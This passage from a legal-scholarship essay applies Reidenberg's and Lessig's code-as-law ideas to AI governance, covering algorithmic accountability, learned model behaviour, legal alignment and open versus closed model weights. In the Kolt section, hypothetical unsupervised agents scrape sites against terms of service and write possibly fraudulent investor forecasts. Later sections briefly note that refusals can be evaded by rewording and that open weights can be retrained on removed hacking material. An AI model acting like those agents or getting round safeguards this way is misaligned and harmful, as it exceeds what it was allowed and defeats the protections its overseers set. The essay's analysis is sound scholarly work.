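Lessig's best reply is that an individual can't choose a design that nobody offers. A shopper may want a website that respects a machine-readable privacy preference, but if no site recognizes such preferences, setting one in the browser accomplishes nothing. Post's argument is strongest when a government chooses badly, because a mistake in a mandatory standard affects everyone at once. Which of them is right probably depends on how easily people can leave, which in turn depends on how deep in the system the rule is.

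Post's objection applies only partly to Reidenberg. Reidenberg valued flexible rules because they let people configure their own systems, and a parent choosing between rating services under PICS is making the kind of uncoordinated choice that Post wanted to protect. But Reidenberg also wanted policymakers to help shape the technology, and some of his tools leave individuals little choice. Someone who objects to a wiretap-ready telephone network can't avoid it by switching to a rival company, because the 1994 law applies to the rival too.

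## What writing on AI governance takes from each

Reidenberg and Lessig wrote about browsers, web filters and copy protection. Later writers have applied their ideas to drones, visa lotteries, medical AI and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Some build on either Reidenberg's or Lessig's work, while others mention both briefly and then use someone else's theory.

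### Two readings of "Lex Informatica"

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at Colorado, makes the fullest use of Reidenberg. Her *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene* (2021) treats "Lex Informatica" as a set of general principles for technology law, and so as an answer to Easterbrook, who had said that the subject would miss such principles. She takes from it that technologists make policy when they set defaults, and that people will still want law because they need to trust the technology they use. For example, nobody wants to get into a driverless car if such cars regularly crash. She also credits Reidenberg with seeing that technology can help solve the problems it causes, as when encryption protects users from a default that exposes their data.

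Kaminski combines this with an idea from the constitutional scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel, who argue that every legal principle has an "imagined regulatory scene", the typical situation its makers had in mind. A new technology can change that situation while the wording of the law stays the same. For example, people who do not want to be photographed have usually been able to see the photographer and object, or to stand behind a fence. A drone can fly over the fence, and its operator may be too far away to shame, so the same law now protects people less. This argument depends on Reidenberg's premise that the fence was already part of the regulation.

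She also writes that much of Lessig's work concerns how the four constraints stop people from doing something bad, while Reidenberg also considered what architecture enables people to do. A website that allows anonymous accounts removes a constraint on harassers, but it also deprives their targets of a defence, since offline they might have identified and shamed the harasser. The difference is only one of emphasis, because Lessig's kids-mode browser was also meant to give parents an ability they lacked.

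*Lex Reformatica* (Katyal 2022) is the foreword to a journal issue on Reidenberg's article and on race and technology law. In it, Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, asks who won and who lost during decades of light regulation. She draws five principles from the issue: reformers should look at infrastructure, recognize the harm that underregulation does to civil rights, pay attention to design, rework the relationship between public and private regulation, and prefer preventing harm to remedying it afterward. Her main AI example comes from Rashida Richardson, who argues that racial segregation in the United States shaped the data used to train algorithms. A system trained on that data can reproduce racial inequality even if nobody wrote a rule about race.

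Katyal and Kaminski disagree about what Reidenberg stood for. Katyal writes that "Lex Informatica" in a sense "typified, and inspired" the early internet scholars' distrust of regulation, but Kaminski says he "didn't just trust the market" and had faith in good lawmaking. Kaminski's reading is closer to "Lex Informatica", which described six ways officials could influence technology. Katyal's description fits Lessig somewhat better, and she quotes his 2004 complaint that overregulation "stifles creativity". But Lessig too wanted legal backing for privacy labels. Katyal also says that Reidenberg's theory "provided the backbone" for Lessig's *Code*, a stronger claim than either man's footnotes support.

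### Will code replace law?

In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) doubt the view of some legal theorists that control by software could displace law altogether. They name Reidenberg and Lessig as pioneers and quote Lessig on how software constrains behavior, but they argue mainly against the later writers Roger Brownsword, Mireille Hildebrandt and William Lucy, who has even announced the "death of law".

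Brownsword describes a golf club that can either penalize players who drive their carts off the path or buy carts whose GPS will not let them leave it. He thinks the second method gives players no norm to follow, because a norm is something a person can choose to break. Ződi and Bódig reply that the norm now applies to the cart's designers and to the owners who choose its settings. These few people become responsible for taking a choice away from many players. In their view, legal guidance keeps its basic character as long as someone is responsible for how the technology affects others.

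They also point out that states were moving in this direction long before the internet. A traditional rule against negligence leaves people to work out how to be careful, while a modern building regulation may specify which fire alarm to install. Rules this detailed are easy to turn into checklists and then into software.

They worry that public authorities will lose control of the process. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to have a complaints procedure and give reasons for their decisions, but largely lets them decide how far freedom of expression extends. The related Digital Markets Act covered 22 services belonging to six companies when they wrote, so officials were in effect drafting rules for particular firms, which often knew more about the technology than the officials did. The same is probably true of advanced AI, since only a few companies can train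 the most capable models. Reidenberg's tools look less powerful here, because an official who wants to influence a standard may depend on the company for the expertise.

### How to show that a program followed its rule

Reidenberg returned to the subject in *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017), an article on automated decisions written with six colleagues from computer science, law and policy. The article examines how anyone outside a computer system can know which rule it executed. For example, a traveller whom airport staff pull aside for a search may wonder whether the computer chose her or an official singled her out on a whim.

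Many legal scholars thought the solution was transparency, and its most obvious form is publishing the source code. Kroll and colleagues argue that this is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. Publishing the rules for choosing tax audits would help people cheat, and a taxpayer who read the published program still could not tell whether it was the one that had selected her.

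"Accountable Algorithms" proposes that designers build systems to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that the system made each decision under announced rules that it applied consistently. Its main example is the diversity visa lottery, in which the US State Department selects applicants at random. A cryptographic *commitment* could help by working like a sealed envelope. Before the draw, the agency would publish a string computed from its program. The string doesn't reveal the program, but it will no longer match if the agency substitutes a different one. A *zero-knowledge proof* could then show that the committed program produced a particular result, without disclosing the other applicants' data. The agency would also need a source of random numbers that it cannot rig.

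This changes an important part of Reidenberg's earlier position. His 1998 table put courts and automatic execution in separate columns. In the 2017 article, tools that act before a decision exist partly to ensure that a court or an oversight body will have evidence when it reviews the decision afterwards. Designers have to plan for this from the start, since it is much harder to add to a finished system.

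Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one, and they discuss techniques for avoiding discrimination. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code. She is right that proof of consistency would not rule out discrimination. A lender could prove that it applied one formula to every applicant, and the formula could still disadvantage people from neighbourhoods that segregation had kept poor.

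### Arguing with a program

Hicks, a computer scientist at University College London, credits Reidenberg and Lessig with the idea of code as law in a single sentence of *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022), but relies much more on the legal theorist Laurence Diver. Diver argues that code is not law, even though it can control people more directly, because it lacks the procedures that make a law legitimate beforehand and let people challenge it afterwards. A court can reinterpret a vague statute years later, but a running program leaves little room for reinterpretation, so designers have to make it legitimate while they are building it.

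In a theory he calls "digisprudence", Diver argues that people should be able to learn where a piece of code came from, what it is for and how it operates. Someone should oversee the code, and the people subject to it should have some choice. The code should also be intelligible and operate with enough delay for people to understand what is happening. Above all, they should be able to contest it. Reidenberg's flexible rules would meet the requirement of choice, but not necessarily the others, since a user can change a setting without learning who chose the default or why.

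Hicks uses these standards to separate two questions that engineers tend to treat as one: whether a system did what its designers specified, and whether what they specified was acceptable. He thinks a zero-knowledge proof of the kind Kroll and colleagues suggest helps only with the first. A judge who received one would learn little more than "computer says yes" or "computer says no". Hicks prefers tamper-evident logs, which record what a system did so that other people can decide what was wrong with it.

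His best example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which did not use AI. Its bugs could make it look as though money was missing from a branch, and the subpostmasters who ran the branches had to cover the losses or face prosecution. Courts presumed that computer evidence was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office did not disclose its log of known errors, so a single defendant could not show that Horizon was faulty. The subpostmasters succeeded only when they sued as a group, which gave them enough money and evidence to force disclosure.

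Hicks admits that more disclosure can reduce confidentiality, and a tax authority would have good reason to prefer a proof to a public log. But a proof is least useful when the operator may have given the system false information, because it can verify the calculation without verifying the inputs.

Evidence is also of little use unless someone has the power to act on it. When an attacker exploited a flawed program on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs contracts as software, everyone could see what had happened. Most of the community adopted a new version of the chain that reversed the theft, and a minority kept the old one. Hicks notes that some of the community's most powerful members wanted the reversal. People whom a company's system has wrongly turned down usually have no such allies.

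### When nobody wrote the rule

Reidenberg and Lessig assumed that somebody had written the rules in a program, even if that person had something else in mind. A web filter contains an instruction to block pages with a certain label, and an engineer can find that instruction and change it. Developers of a neural network instead write a training program that adjusts a very large number of parameters until the network's outputs score well. The finished model may refuse some requests or favour one diagnosis over another, but no line of code specifies this behaviour, and the developers may not have foreseen it. Many models also pick their outputs partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

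Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, conclude that regulators cannot directly analyze, specify or audit AI systems as they could earlier technologies, because the systems' behavior emerges from training rather than intentional design. They would still keep part of the traditional model, in which an expert agency oversees a dangerous industry such as aviation or nuclear power. Kroll and colleagues (2017) had already noted part of the problem when they wrote that a machine learning system's source code shows how it learns but not the decision rule it has learned.

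*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) applies Lessig's slogan to diagnostic AI. When a hospital adopts a diagnostic system, the choice of training data, the mathematical target used in training and the screen layout all affect which diagnoses a doctor considers. In this sense the design already regulates medicine. But Aiersilan, citing Judge and colleagues, argues that Lessig's reasoning does not carry over directly because AI systems, unlike statutes, are random and adaptive.

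Randomness is the weaker of these two objections. Tax authorities audit some people at random, and the possibility of an audit still affects how people fill in their forms. A model that refuses a request 95 times in 100 will stop most people who ask once but not someone who asks a hundred times, so a rule enforced this way is less self-executing than a password. The objection about adaptation applies to systems that keep learning after release, but many models keep the same parameters until the developer issues a new version.

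The objection from Judge and colleagues is harder to answer because it concerns whether anyone knows what the rule is. But it does not refute the basic claim Reidenberg and Lessig share. Both accepted that a design can impose a rule nobody intended, and a patient or loan applicant faces the same result whether a programmer wrote the rule or a network learned it. People also remain responsible for the system, since choosing one nobody can interpret over one people can interpret and govern is itself a design decision, as Kroll and colleagues observe in a footnote.

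Reidenberg's distinction between immutable and flexible rules is harder to apply to AI models. A model's learned refusal looks immutable because users have no setting to change it, yet a user may get around it by rewording the request. Some of the tools he proposed for government are also less effective. An official cannot require a precise behavior from a model the way Congress required a chip in digital tape recorders, because the developer may not know how to guarantee that behavior. Making companies liable for results probably carries over best, because it doesn't require officials to know how the technology works.

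Lessig's claim that people can change code applies less strongly to AI models. Developers can retrain a model, but they cannot be sure what else will change. His kids-mode law relied on a feature that Congress could describe and that the FBI could check with a simple program. Inspectors would have to run many tests on a trained model and estimate how often it fails.

Developers also surround their models with ordinary software, to which both theories still apply. Aiersilan's own remedy is an example. The AI system would send its ranked diagnoses to a doctor, who would also see the patient's data directly and would have to endorse or override the recommendation before anyone acted on it. Hospitals would protect doctors from liability for overriding a flawed recommendation. The review step is architecture in Lessig's sense, and the liability protection uses legal rules to make sure the step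 works as intended.

### Putting law into the model

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) begins with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who in 1976, two decades before "Lex Informatica", described the programmer as "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver". Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, thinks this was accurate until recently, but that programmers are now giving up some of their authority to AI agents.

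He describes a start-up whose founder instructs a team of agents and then leaves them alone. One collects data from websites, perhaps in breach of their terms of service. Another studies patents for product ideas, and a third writes forecasts for investors that may be misleading enough to count as fraud. The agents aren't legal persons, and it may be hard to hold the founder liable for what they did. Kaminski's method is useful because much of the law on fraud presupposes a human being who intends to deceive and can fear punishment.

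*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how developers can build AI systems that follow the law. This reverses Lessig's slogan, which is about code acting as law. Most developers now train their models on rules they have written themselves, such as Anthropic's "constitution" or OpenAI's "model spec". Kolt and colleagues object that the decisions behind these documents are often opaque and get too little public input or scrutiny. Their objection is very close to Lessig's complaint about code writers. No legislature has voted on a company's model rules, though they may affect more people than many statutes do.

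The survey divides the field into three kinds of work. Researchers can train models to obey the content of legal rules, for example by avoiding fraud even where the law does not formally apply to an AI system. They can adapt methods of legal interpretation, so that a model handles an unclear instruction somewhat as a judge handles an unclear statute. They can also borrow legal concepts as a pattern for building trust and cooperation. Kolt and colleagues present these approaches as a minimum standard, to be used alongside other safety work and the regulation of companies.

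The proposal again raises Johnson and Post's question about borders. An agent might follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer is based or where its user lives, and those laws may conflict. The problem of learned behavior also remains, since training a model to obey the law does not guarantee that it will. Diver's standards would still matter for a model that usually obeyed, because someone harmed by its reading of a statute would need a way to dispute that reading with a person who has the authority to correct it.

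### Two ways to limit hacking skills

Reidenberg's distinction between immutable and flexible rules might apply to a trained model. Suppose two developers want to keep their AI models from helping people break into computers. The open developer removes material about cyberattacks from the training data and publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The closed developer leaves the material in and keeps the weights on its own machines. It gives the public a version with strong safeguards and lets approved security researchers use the same model without them.

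For most people, the closed developer's rule would be more immutable than the open developer's. The open developer's rule is deep in the system, and no setting will put the missing material back, but Reidenberg's example of the browser log showed that it also matters who controls the machine. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could download the open model and train a copy on the missing material. Only the closed model's developer could decide who gets a version without the safeguards, even though the same model can run with or without them.

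Lessig would ask who chose these rules and who can see them. A company chose them in both cases, and users might find them hard to recognize even if both companies announced what they had done. If the closed model refuses a request, the user at least knows that something has blocked it. Someone who gets a poor answer about a software vulnerability from the open model cannot easily tell whether the developer removed the relevant material or the model is bad at the task. Outside researchers could download the open model and measure what it can do, but the weights would not contain a list of the documents the developer removed.
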